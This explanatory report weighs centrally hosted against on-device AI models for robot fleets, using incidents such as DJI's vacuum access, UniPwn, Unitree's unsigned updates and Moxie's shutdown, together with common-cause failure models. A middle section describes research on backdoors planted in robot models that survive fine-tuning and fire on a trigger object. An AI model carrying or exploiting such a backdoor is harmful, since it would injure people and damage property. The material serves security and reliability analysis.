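The table holds only if the provider's servers check permissions properly. A customer's account should reach only that customer's robots, but Azdoufal's token reached about 7,000 DJI robots because the servers did not enforce that limit. Restricting each credential to its own robot would have kept the token within the limit the table gives for a customer's account.

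Robots with on-device models can still share weaknesses. A sign that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the other copies, wherever they run. But the attacker has to put the sign in front of each robot, while an attacker who controls the server of a hosted model can reach all the robots from there.

Researchers have paid less attention to some of the weak points that matter most for a fleet. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences by where the attacker first gets in. The attacks are concentrated on what robots perceive and on the interfaces that turn a model's decisions into actions. Networks, the software that passes messages between components, and long-term memory have been studied much less. DJI's flaw was in its network service, and Azdoufal's changes to Eiliko went partly through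 its memory. Liu and colleagues caution that the number of papers on a weakness measures researchers' interest, not the chance of an attack.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-known example of one mistake reaching millions of machines involved ordinary computers. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes a program called Falcon that looks for signs of attack. The company regularly sends Falcon small files describing new threats to look for. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it sent a faulty file to Windows computers. The file made Falcon try to read a value that wasn't there, and because Falcon runs in the most privileged part of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

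Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers failed, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike had a program to check such files before release, but a bug in it let this one through.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but most of those that had crashed could not receive the correction. Each time they restarted, Falcon loaded the bad file and crashed Windows again, often before the computer could connect to the network. Some downloaded the corrected file in time after repeated restarts. For many of the others, someone had to start the computer in a special mode and delete the file, which on encrypted machines also required a recovery key. CrowdStrike said on July 25, six days after the crash, that more than 97% of Falcon's Windows installations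 were back online.

The CrowdStrike outage was a common-cause failure, in which several machines fail from one shared cause. A robot maker could cause one by sending an over-the-air update that crashes robots as they start. If a technician needed 20 minutes to revive each of 10,000 robots, the work would take more than 3,300 hours, not counting travel. Robots with on-device models could fail this way too, so the outage is more an argument against careless remote updates than against central hosting.

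### Why a faulty hosted model may be easier to reverse

When a provider puts a faulty model on its server, the software on each robot stays the same, so the robot can still start, connect to the network and request its next movement. Once the provider rolls the model back, the robot recovers without a technician's visit.

A bad reply from the server could still crash the program that receives it. CrowdStrike's file was data, not a new version of Falcon, so a robot maker can't assume that the robot's software is safe just because the server never changes it. But a robot normally doesn't need to keep a reply after using it. When it restarts, it can request a new one, whereas the Windows computers kept reading the same bad file from their disks.

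Central hosting can spread a mistake to every robot at once. Over-the-air updates reach a fleet gradually, which can delay repairs but also limit how many robots a mistake reaches. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 robots install a faulty update each day and engineers notice the fault after one day. They can stop the update before it reaches the other 9,000. If the same mistake were in a hosted model and the provider switched all the robots over at once, every robot in use that day would have the fault. A provider can switch robots to a new hosted model gradually, but it has to decide to do so in advance.

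Quick withdrawal also helps less when a fault causes accidents often. If a faulty model goes live on 2,000 working robots and the provider removes it after 78 minutes, the robots will have worked a combined 2,600 hours with it. In that time, a fault that causes one accident per 1,000 hours of work would cause two or three accidents, while one that causes an accident every ten hours would cause about 260.

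Some of the damage may also outlast the faulty model. A household robot may keep notes about the home, on its own computer or on the server, so that it doesn't have to relearn the layout every day. If the faulty model has recorded the stove as a shelf, restoring the old model will not correct the note. The provider would have to find every note the faulty model wrote and work out which to delete.

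## Why models on the robot may be safer

A household robot that runs its own model can keep working while its maker's servers are down. Because those servers don't control its movements from moment to moment, an intruder on them can't do so either. The owner may also be free to refuse new versions of the model.

The advantage of running models on the robot is clearest in an outage, because a server failure cuts the whole fleet off from a hosted model at once, while a failure in one robot's own computer leaves the others working.

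The freedom to refuse an update mainly helps owners who can judge it. A hospital with 40 delivery robots could install a new model on one, watch that robot for a week, and keep the model off the other 39 if the robot starts driving too close to patients. Most households can't run such a test, and a household that refuses every update also misses the repairs. Some robots install updates automatically, so their owners can't refuse them.

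### A vendor's case for deciding on the robot

Kate Kidd, vice president of product at SoftBank Robotics America, which supplies floor-cleaning robots to businesses, argues for local decisions in an interview. Asked whether someone could take over the company's machines as Azdoufal did with DJI's vacuums, she says no. The robots make the critical decisions about navigation, obstacles and safety themselves, and they keep working if the internet connection fails. The company has also switched off remote steering. Kidd argues that robots that make these decisions themselves need fewer trusted paths that outsiders could use, and that an attacker who came on site and broke into one would get only that robot's data.

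Kidd is promoting these robots and gives no test results. Most of the robots' data is stored in the cloud, and the company normally updates them over the mobile phone network. Someone who took over the update system could plausibly still reach the whole fleet, and Kidd acknowledges that remote updates make strong authentication more important. The ban on remote steering is a policy that the company might relax to teach a robot a new job, such as cleaning bathrooms.

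Running the model on the robot probably still makes an attack harder. An intruder in the update system has to build a working update and wait for the robots to install it, while an intruder on a hosted model's server can change a robot's next movement. However, SoftBank's floor-cleaning robots are weak evidence that a general-purpose robot could manage without a server, because cleaning a floor is a much narrower job than following spoken instructions around a kitchen.

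### Three senses of "independent"

The claim that on-device models fail independently can mean three things. Robots have independent flaws if finding a mistake in one robot's software is no evidence of mistakes in the others. They have independent triggering if the events that set off a flaw happen to different robots at different times. They have independent reach if breaking into one robot, or sending it a bad change, doesn't make the others any easier to reach.

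Copies of one model share the same flaws, so if one copy mistakes a glass hob for a worktop, they all do. Owners who skip updates create some variety, because a flaw introduced in version 5 is missing from robots still running version 4.

Triggering is more often independent from one robot to the next. Suppose that on an ordinary day each of 10,000 robots has a 1 in 10,000 chance of putting plastic on a hot hob. The fleet will average about one accident a day. If the accidents are independent, a day with ten or more should come about once in 9 million days. But on a holiday when most households cook a large meal, the chance for each robot might rise to 1 in 100, and the fleet would have about 100 accidents without any attack.

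However, a hosted model gets the same protection, because a flaw that has been in it for months also causes accidents one kitchen at a time. For ordinary accidents, then, independent triggering is not a reason to prefer on-device models. Their advantage is that a bad change or an intruder may have to get to each robot separately. In their survey of attacks, Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish where an attack enters from how far it spreads, which may be within one robot, from robot to robot, or across a fleet.

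### UniPwn: one set of keys for many robots

UniPwn, a group of flaws in Unitree's robots, is a good test of independent reach because an attacker could exploit it without accessing any server. Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed it on September 20, 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that it affected the company's Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids.

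The flaws were in the way a robot joins its owner's Wi-Fi network. The owner sends the robot the network's name and password, encrypted, over Bluetooth. But Unitree had built fixed encryption keys into the robots' software, and Makris had posted those keys online in July. Anyone with the keys who was within Bluetooth range could pass as the owner and hide commands in the network's name or password. The robot would then run the commands with full control of its operating system.

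The robots shared this flaw because they shared software. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, says in its vulnerability database that the four models have common firmware (the basic software that runs a device) and that all Unitree's firmware descends from one codebase. A humanoid and a robot dog could therefore have the same weakness. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), says that every robot of these four models with current firmware was exposed. It lists tested firmware versions only for the Go2 and G1, so the claim about the other two models seems to rest on the shared code.

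Makris and Finisterre said that an infected robot could automatically search for other Unitree robots in Bluetooth range and infect them. They did not publish a demonstration of this, and the program they released only made a robot reboot. Their claim is plausible, because a robot with a Bluetooth radio and the shared keys has what it needs to attack nearby robots. If each infected robot in a warehouse infected one more every ten minutes, one infected robot would become 64 within an hour. A robot kept in a house with no other robots would have none to infect, at least until its owner took it near others.

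Running the AI on each robot keeps an attack on one from reaching the others only if the robots can't infect each other. UniPwn is not evidence about whether the affected robots' AI models were safe, and moving a model to or from a server would not have fixed the Bluetooth flaw.

Makris also warned that an attacker could stop an infected robot from installing new firmware. In that case, an update would not remove the attacker even if the owner wanted it. The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and in July, according to AHA!, the company indicated that a fix might take years. On September 29, nine days after the researchers went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. (It has since repaired the cloud part of a separate G1 flaw, but The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) found no confirmed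 fix for the part on the robot.)

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and turn off Bluetooth. Only a robot with its model on board could keep working on such a network. But he added that owners would have to hack the robot to secure it properly, which few of them could do.

Many owners may not know that their robot has an outside connection. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a Unitree G1 and monitored its network traffic. The robot stayed connected to outside servers and sent them sound, images and data about its surroundings and movements, without notifying the user or asking for explicit consent. Mayoral-Vilches also ran an AI program on the G1 that mapped Unitree's cloud systems and prepared an attack on them. If such an attack succeeded,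 an attacker could use one captured robot to get into the servers that connect to the others.

### Updates that a robot cannot check

An on-device model is only as trustworthy as the updates the robot accepts. In February 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in how Unitree's robots check updates. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* explains that the robots cannot distinguish Unitree's firmware from an attacker's or a hobbyist's. Unitree encrypts its update files, but anyone can work out the key from numbers stored in the robot's update program. The same key encrypts and decrypts, so anyone who can read an update can also write one. The usual protection is a digital signature, which any robot can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

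NIST (2026) says the flaw appeared to affect all the products Unitree offered on February 26, 2026. It also says nobody had publicly documented a way to get an altered update onto a robot without its owner's knowledge. An attacker would therefore have needed the owner's help or another weakness. Control of Unitree's update server might have been enough, because the robots could not reliably reject altered updates from it. If they had checked signatures, an intruder on that server would also have had to steal the signing key.

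The flaw had one benefit for owners, who could in principle install software Unitree had not written, including their own fixes. A signature check that nobody can override keeps attackers out, but it also lets the maker decide what runs on a robot someone else owns.

### Backdoors that arrive with the model

An attacker doesn't need to reach any robots if robot builders install the attacker's model themselves. Builders often take a published model and train it further on their own tasks (fine-tuning). *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor could survive fine-tuning. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a chosen trigger. The attacker in the study could alter the model before its release, but had no access to it afterwards and never saw the builders' data.

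The researchers first fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks to see which parts changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements or take in the robot's own position. They then planted the backdoor only in the stable parts, using demonstrations in which an everyday object, such as a blue mug, was paired with the wrong movements. Finally, they fine-tuned the altered model on clean data, as an unsuspecting builder would.

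The backdoor mostly survived fine-tuning. On a real robot arm that knocked objects over, covered them with a towel or put them in a box, the attack still scored 79.8% afterward, compared with 36.6% for an earlier method.

The score measures how much of the model's normal success disappears when the trigger is in view, with a deduction if the model also gets worse without the trigger. In one set of simulated tasks, a clean model succeeded 96.2% of the time with the trigger in view, and the altered model 2.0%. Without the trigger, the clean model succeeded 96.9% of the time and the altered model 95.6%. The score is therefore (1 − 2.0 ÷ 96.2) × (95.6 ÷ 96.9), or 96.6%. Any failure counts, so missing the box counts the same as hitting somebody. The result is strong evidence that a backdoor can outlast fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about how much physical harm it could do.

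A builder who never tested the altered model near a blue mug would probably not notice the backdoor. Robots from competing manufacturers could also share it if the manufacturers all started from the same model, even if each trained its copy differently. Mugs would trigger the backdoor in one kitchen at a time, but an attacker who wanted many accidents at once could try a trigger that many robots would see on the same day, such as a pattern in a television advertisement, although Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

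A company that hosts its model can also start from a backdoored one, but it can withdraw the model from every robot once somebody discovers the backdoor. If the model runs on the robots themselves, each manufacturer has to replace its own copies.

### Moxie: withdrawal for lack of money

A provider that hosts a model centrally can switch it off for everyone, even if it is harmless. Moxie was a companion robot for children aged 5 to 10. Its conversation, jokes and games needed a constant connection to an AI system in the cloud, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). Moxie's maker, Embodied, announced in December 2024 that it was closing because an investor had withdrawn at the last minute. Embodied told parents in its *Closing FAQs* that the robots would probably stop working within days and could not run locally. The company's terms of service allowed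 it to end the service at any time without notice.

Embodied later released OpenMoxie, a program that lets owners keep their robots working by running a server for Moxie at home. But a robot could use it only after installing one last over-the-air update, and Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* warned that the company's servers would close by January 30. Owners therefore needed Embodied's servers one more time before they could stop depending on them. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die* suggests that many may have missed the update or been unable to complete the setup. In *Rip Moxie*, Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026) studied the company's announcements and owners' reactions online, and concluded that the closure had left parents with both the technical work and the job of helping their children say goodbye.

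When Moxie shut down, children mainly lost a companion. If a robot that helps a disabled person out of bed stopped in the same way, its owner could be in danger. An on-device model would remove that danger, at least until something in the robot broke.

OpenMoxie would not keep the robot's flaws under control, though, because Embodied said it would provide no patches for it. If someone discovered that Moxie gave children dangerous advice, volunteers might write a correction, but nobody could withdraw the program from every home. When the maker of a hosted robot closes and its servers shut down, the robot becomes useless, but the flaws in its model can no longer hurt anyone.

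The 72 participants in a study of the closure, *I don't Want You to Die* (2025), were split on whether the service should have continued, with nearly equal numbers for and against and many unsure. Some argued that developers should design robots that do not depend wholly on one company, and one suggested publishing the software so that families could run their own servers.

### Governments that distrust the maker

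A government may object to a central channel even when the robot's owner and maker accept it. On July 28, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment judged to pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Devices on the list cannot get the FCC approval that most electronic devices need before they can be sold in the United States.

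The notice covers mobile robots made in any foreign country, not just Chinese robots as people often say, unless the US military exempts them. The company's nationality does not matter, and only new models are affected. The FCC's fact sheet (2026) says that owners may keep their robots, shops may go on selling models the agency has already approved, and federal agencies may buy what they like. However, Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) notes that the House of Representatives had passed a defence bill six days earlier that would stop the military from buying humanoid robots from foreign adversaries.

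The FCC acted on a finding by national security agencies, which warned that hostile parties could spy on Americans through the robots' data or "remotely commandeer the robots". The law firm K&L Gates explains in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) that the agencies relied on incidents including UniPwn and the access to about 7,000 robot vacuums.

Putting the model on the robot would not remove a manufacturer from the list. According to K&L Gates, the definition covers the software and model weights that control a robot, whether they are local or remote. However, it applies only to robots with a network connection above a certain speed, so a robot with no connection would fall outside it. This suggests that the agencies are more worried about the connection than about where the model runs.

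The rules also serve industrial policy. A robot stays off the list if American components make up more than 65% of its value, no matter how badly its maker has secured it.

Better security might not satisfy the agencies, because they distrust the people who hold the signing keys. Robert Little, a robotics adviser interviewed in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), thinks the US government acted against more than individual companies because the Chinese government has authority over every company operating in China. A signature check stops a stranger's update, but it would accept one that a government had ordered the manufacturer to sign. An owner who can inspect and refuse updates has some protection against this, but a customer of a hosted model has less because the provider can change the model without sending anything to inspect.

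Unitree's response has mainly concerned its sales. Ma (2026), in *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the company told investors its main current models could stay on sale in the United States but future ones might not be allowed in. The article includes no response from Unitree to the security findings. China's commerce ministry said the restrictions discriminate against Chinese companies despite their neutral wording, and threatened countermeasures.

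The listing would also have blocked repairs to robots that Americans already owned. Under rules the FCC adopted in 2025, manufacturers may not modify equipment on the list, even with a security update to a previously approved model. On the day of the listing, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) suspended that rule until at least January 1, 2029, for software updates that protect consumers. Unitree can therefore keep sending software to its robots in American homes and laboratories. Without that channel, their owners would have to live with flaws like UniPwn.

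## How to weigh faster repair against shared failure

A provider that can correct 10,000 robots in a day prevents many scattered accidents, but it also risks causing a large number at once. Counting both the accidents prevented and the accidents caused as incidents per year makes them easier to compare. An incident here is any time a robot injures someone or damages something. The example below uses illustrative numbers because nobody has measured them for a real fleet of hosted robots.

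### Incidents while a correction is on its way

Suppose engineers have found that a model puts plastic on hot stoves, and they have a corrected version ready. Every robot still using the old version has some chance of causing an incident each day. The expected number of incidents a year from flaws of this kind is

k · N · r · T

where N is the number of robots, k is the number of such flaws a year, r is the number of incidents per day that one flaw causes in one robot, and T is the mean exposure time in days. Exposure time here runs from the moment the correction is ready until the robot is using it.

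Suppose a fleet of 10,000 robots has five flaws a year, each causing one incident per 10,000 robot-days (r = 0.0001). If the model is hosted and the provider replaces it within a day, T is 1 and the fleet has 5 × 10,000 × 0.0001 × 1 = 5 incidents a year.

If the model runs on the robots, the correction arrives more slowly. Suppose that in every 30-day period, half of the robots that still need the update install it. Half the fleet still has the flaw after 30 days, a quarter after 60 and an eighth after 90. Because some robots take much longer than 30 days to update, the mean exposure time is 30 ÷ ln 2, or 43.3 days. The fleet then has about 216 incidents a year, 211 more than with central hosting.

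Exposure time as defined here leaves out the period before a correction exists. If finding and correcting each flaw took 100 days in both arrangements, there would be 505 incidents a year with hosting and 716 without it. Hosting would still prevent 211 incidents a year, but that would be 30% of the total instead of 98%.

### The break-even point

Central hosting adds a second kind of harm, from failures that reach the whole fleet. These cause p · q · N incidents a year on average. The chance of such a failure in a given year, whether through a bad change to the model or an intruder on the server, is p, and q is the share of the N robots that then cause an incident. Many robots would be charging or doing something harmless at the time, so this example assumes q is 0.1. One such failure in a fleet of 10,000 would then cause 1,000 incidents. The example also assumes, for now, that robots with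 on-device models never fail together.

Hosting then causes fewer incidents on average as long as

p · q · N < k · N · r · (T on-device − T hosted)

N cancels, which leaves p · q < 5 × 0.0001 × 42.3, or 0.021. If q is 0.1, hosting causes more incidents only if fleet-wide failures happen more than about once every five years (p above about 0.21). A provider that had one every ten years would average 105 incidents a year, about half as many as the on-device fleet.

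The size of the fleet does not affect the break-even point if p is the same for large and small fleets. However, p may differ, because large fleets may attract more attacks. Fleet size also determines the size of the worst event. The same failure would cause 100 incidents in a fleet of 1,000 robots and 100,000 in a fleet of a million.

How often the provider changes its model also affects p, because each change could introduce a flaw. If five repairs a year were the only source of fleet-wide failures, hosting would be safer as long as each repair had less than about a 4% chance of causing one. A provider that changed its model every week would need to keep the chance below 0.4% per change.

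### Which assumptions decide the result

The break-even point depends heavily on how quickly on-device robots install updates. The table keeps the other numbers from the example.

| Time for half of the remaining robots to update | Mean exposure time | On-device incidents a year | Hosting loses if fleet-wide failures are more frequent than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.4 days | 7 | once in 450 years |
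| 7 days | 10.1 days | 50 | once in 22 years |
| 30 days | 43.3 days | 216 | once in 5 years |
| 90 days | 129.8 days | 649 | once in 19 months |

If robots install updates automatically overnight, central hosting has almost no advantage in repair speed, and even a very rare fleet-wide failure outweighs that advantage. The argument therefore depends heavily on how long repairs actually take.

The incident rate r matters just as much. If a flaw causes one incident per million robot-days instead of one per 10,000, slow updates cause only about two extra incidents a year in the on-device fleet. Assuming half of the robots still awaiting the update install it every 30 days, hosting would then be less safe if it had more than one fleet-wide failure in about 470 years. Hosting helps most when flaws are frequent and dangerous and owners are slow to update, and helps less for a mature product with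 few serious flaws.

Making hosted repairs even faster does little compared with lowering p. In the example, cutting the hosted exposure time from a day to an hour would prevent about 5 incidents a year, while cutting p from 0.1 to 0.09 would prevent 10. An extra day of tests before each repair would add about 5 incidents a year, so it is worthwhile if it lowers p by more than about 0.005.

The share q deserves as much attention as p. An attack timed for when most owners are cooking could raise q well above 0.1. If q were 0.5, the break-even value of p would fall from 0.21 to 0.04.

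### On-device robots that share an update channel

The comparison so far assumes that the on-device fleet has no fleet-wide failures. That is too generous if all its robots take updates from one server, because the fleet then has its own p and q. In that case, hosting causes fewer incidents on average as long as its p · q exceeds the on-device fleet's by less than 0.021. If the two products were equal, the shared failures would cancel out and hosting would still cause fewer incidents, however large p was.

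An honest mistake in an update will probably cause fewer incidents when robots install updates separately than when a central host changes them all at once, because a bad update spreads as slowly as a fix does. If half of the robots still without the update install it every 30 days, only about 2.3% install it on the first day, or 230 in a fleet of 10,000. If engineers stop the update then and a tenth of those robots cause an incident, there are 23 incidents, compared with 1,000 if the whole fleet had received it.

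The on-device provider therefore also faces a trade-off. Suppose it sends out one bad update every ten years and always notices after a day. If half of the remaining robots update every day, the fleet averages about 57 incidents a year, mostly from bad updates. If half update every 30 days, it averages 219, nearly all from old flaws. If half update every three days, it averages 42, fewer than the 105 of a hosted fleet with the same p. However, this comparison assumes that the hosted provider switches every robot at once, which it doesn't have to do.

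Slow updates give much less protection against a patient attacker. Someone who controls the update server could send out software that behaves normally for 90 days, then trigger it on every robot that has installed it. By then seven-eighths of the robots would have it, so the attack would cause about 875 incidents, almost as many as the attack on the hosted fleet.

### When a thousand incidents at once are worse

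A calculation of expected harm gives 1,000 incidents in one afternoon the same weight as 1,000 spread over five years. That is about right for melted watering cans, since the owners lose the same number either way. It is wrong when the people who limit the damage can handle only a limited number of incidents at once.

Suppose every incident injures one person, the whole fleet is in one city, and the city's hospitals can treat 100 injured people at once. People who get a bed have a 1% chance of dying, and the others have a 5% chance. The on-device fleet's 216 scattered injuries lead to about 2 deaths a year. One fleet-wide failure with 1,000 injuries leads to 46. If that happens every ten years, the hosted fleet averages 4.7 deaths a year. It injures half as many people as the on-device fleet but kills twice as many. Counting deaths instead of injuries therefore lowers the break-even value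 of p from 0.21 to about 0.05.

The result depends on the robots being in one place. If the same fleet were spread evenly over 50 cities, each city would have 20 injured people and enough hospital room for all of them. A regulator would therefore need to know how many of a provider's robots work in the area served by the same hospital or fire brigade, as well as the total.

Simultaneous failure can also disable the backups. If one of a hospital's 40 delivery robots fails, the hospital can send another, but if all 40 stop together, nurses have to carry the medicines themselves.

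A burst of incidents is much harder to miss than scattered accidents, but noticing it helps only if there is still time to stop the robots before most of the harm is done.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Reliability engineers have worked on shared failures since the 1970s, mainly for nuclear plants, where a safety system may have several copies of a part in case one breaks. A common-cause failure can disable all the copies together. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, divides the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several items to the root cause. In the CrowdStrike outage, the root cause was the faulty file and the coupling factor was the program that loaded it on millions of computers.

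The most widely used model of such failures is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides a part's failure rate λ into an independent portion and a shared portion:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

β is the fraction of the part's failures that come from shared causes. Even a small β can defeat a backup. Suppose a robot has two emergency-stop circuits, either of which can halt it, and each has about a 1% chance of failing between inspections. If the circuits fail independently, the average chance of finding both broken when someone needs them is about 1 in 30,000. If 5% of failures are shared, it is about 1 in 3,600, and nearly all of that comes from the shared failures. The international safety standard IEC 61508 has a checklist for estimating β, which gives 0.5% to 5% for the logic in a safety system and 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices that act on their signals.

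In fleets, β distinguishes robots that are equally dangerous on average but fail in different ways. At the break-even point in the worked example, a robot in either fleet causes about 0.022 incidents a year. β is 0 for the on-device robot and about 0.98 for the hosted one, because almost all the hosted robot's expected harm comes from the rare day when the whole fleet goes wrong.

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause makes every item fail. A later version, the binomial failure rate model, describes robots better. In it, shocks strike the whole group at random, and each item has some chance of failing in each shock. The rate of shocks corresponds to p, and each robot's chance of causing an incident corresponds to q.

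Software is harder to fit into these models, because copies with the same defect fail together only if something triggers the defect in all of them at once. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, estimated β for eight identical processors that decide whether to shut down a nuclear reactor. The processors work in four pairs, each with its own sensors. They estimated that 43% of a processor's software failures would affect all eight processors, 57% only its own pair, and 0.3% that processor alone. For hardware failures, they estimated that 4.5% would affect all eight.

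These figures come from scoring the design against a checklist, because data on real failures were too scarce. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but the reasoning also applies to robots. Most ordinary accidents in separate kitchens happen independently, but a bad change that disturbs every movement needs no special trigger, and an intruder can supply the trigger for a flaw that does need one.

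### The software monoculture argument

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) is the best-known warning about millions of identical machines. It targeted Microsoft, whose Windows system then ran on more than nine in ten personal computers. A trade association that had long opposed Microsoft's dominance published it.

Computers running the same software have the same vulnerabilities, so the author of a worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to the next) has to guess very little about the next target. Backup machines protect against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that can reach the backups too, which only machines of a different kind will survive. Geer and colleagues concluded from this that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

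They also noted that when the Slammer worm struck, Microsoft's fix was already six months old. Many ordinary users did not know how to install fixes, and operators of critical systems were afraid that installing one might break something, so T was far too long. A hosted model shortens T because owners no longer have to install fixes, but it is also a complete monoculture.

Bruce Schneier, one of the seven authors, later found weaknesses in the argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010), he observed that the Storm worm had infected between 1 and 10 million computers out of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system still had different firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. So q in the formula can be very small. If q were 0.01, hosting would be worse in the worked example only if there were more than two fleet-wide failures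 a year.

However, Storm is a poor guide to hosted robots, because a worm has to break into each computer, while a hosted model's server is already connected to every working robot. The low figure is more relevant to attacks that spread from robot to robot, as UniPwn's discoverers said it could.

Schneier's other two objections are to variety as a remedy. Variety costs money and requires expertise, and one system that experts have locked down may be safer than two that nobody knows well. Two kinds of system are also only slightly more varied than one. Suppose a provider divides its 10,000 robots between two separately hosted models, each with a 10% chance of failing in a year. The expected harm from shared failures stays at 100 incidents a year. A typical failure causes 500 incidents instead of 1,000, but the chance of at least one failure in a year rises from 10% to 19%. If dividing the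 engineers' attention raises each model's chance of failure to 15%, the expected harm rises to 150 incidents a year. Splitting the fleet makes sense for someone worried most about a single large failure, but it doesn't lower the expected harm and may raise it.

Businesses often accept the risk of uniformity. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer that airlines standardise their aircraft because that makes them cheaper to buy, run and maintain, even though one design defect could then ground the whole fleet. But an airline can ground its aircraft while they are safely parked. The comparison suits robots that stop when a shared failure occurs, and is much less reassuring if they keep moving.

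Uniformity can also prevent attacks. The US Air Force requested a workshop on the risks of its plan to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers, and *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports the results. The workshop distinguished attacks that exploit mistakes in how a machine was set up from attacks that exploit flaws in the software itself. A single setup chosen by experts protects against the first kind but makes the second more damaging. The participants believed that setup mistakes were the more common weakness at the time, although they had no data to confirm it, and they expected attackers to turn to software flaws once setup mistakes became harder to exploit. The report also warned that little was known about the risks of having hundreds of thousands of simple terminals depend on a few data centres, because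 nobody had yet tried it. A large fleet of centrally hosted robots would be a similar experiment, with the added risk of physical harm.

### Programs that fail together

The case for variety assumes that separately built systems fail at different times. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) by having 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted.

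Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst succeeded 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 130 times. They actually did so 1,255 times, and on two cases eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults the researchers found appeared in more than one program, and programs from different universities shared faults. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these. People working separately made the same mistakes, apparently because some parts of the problem were harder than others.

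The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for every application. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. Their main finding has since held up in a close repetition with AI, reported in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to coding agents built on 23 different models, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs had the same geometrical error, drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle enclosing them.

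Variety still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number fell from 387 to 131. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Voting could not remove errors that most members of a group shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

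Voting helps less when all the programs come from the same language model. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve language models, mostly small or older ones. Majority voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, and 24% when all five came from the same model.

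All three experiments concern written programs, whereas a robot's model learns its behaviour from data. But competing robot makers may well train on similar data and find the same things difficult, so two separately trained models could both mistake a glass hob for a worktop. A city that limits any one maker to half its robots therefore gets less protection against such flaws than it might expect. It gets better protection against a stolen key or a careless server change, since these usually affect only one company's robots.

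### Why p is the hardest number to find

A provider can learn T by watching one update spread through its fleet, and it can estimate r from accident reports. It cannot learn p in a similar way, because fleet-wide failures should be rare and even one may be a disaster. If such failures happen at random, a provider needs about 14 years without one to be 95% confident that p is below the 0.21 of the worked example. For the fleet that updates overnight, where the break-even point is one failure in 450 years, it would need well over 1,000 years without a failure. Several providers could pool their records, but only if their systems were similar enough to compare and did not fail for the same reasons.

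Butler and Finelli similarly argue, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that statistical testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Combining several programs and multiplying their failure rates does not solve the problem, because that calculation assumes the programs fail independently, which testing also cannot establish at such low rates.

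A provider's claim that its p is one in 1,000 therefore has to rest on how it protects its servers and checks its changes. Its claim that it repairs flaws quickly is much easier to test, because vulnerability reports and update records often include dates.

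## How long repairs take in the cloud and on the robot

In the worked example, hosting the model got each correction to the robots about 42 days sooner. That figure leaves out the time a repair takes before engineers have a correction ready, which can be estimated from the dates in recent vulnerability reports. Most of these reports concern security flaws, not mistakes by an AI model, and none describes a company replacing a hosted model that moves robots. They are still useful because companies would correct a model through the same kinds of channel.

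### The five stages of a repair

Someone has to notice a flaw before engineers can find its cause, write a fix, check it and deliver it. Central hosting makes only the delivery nearly instant.

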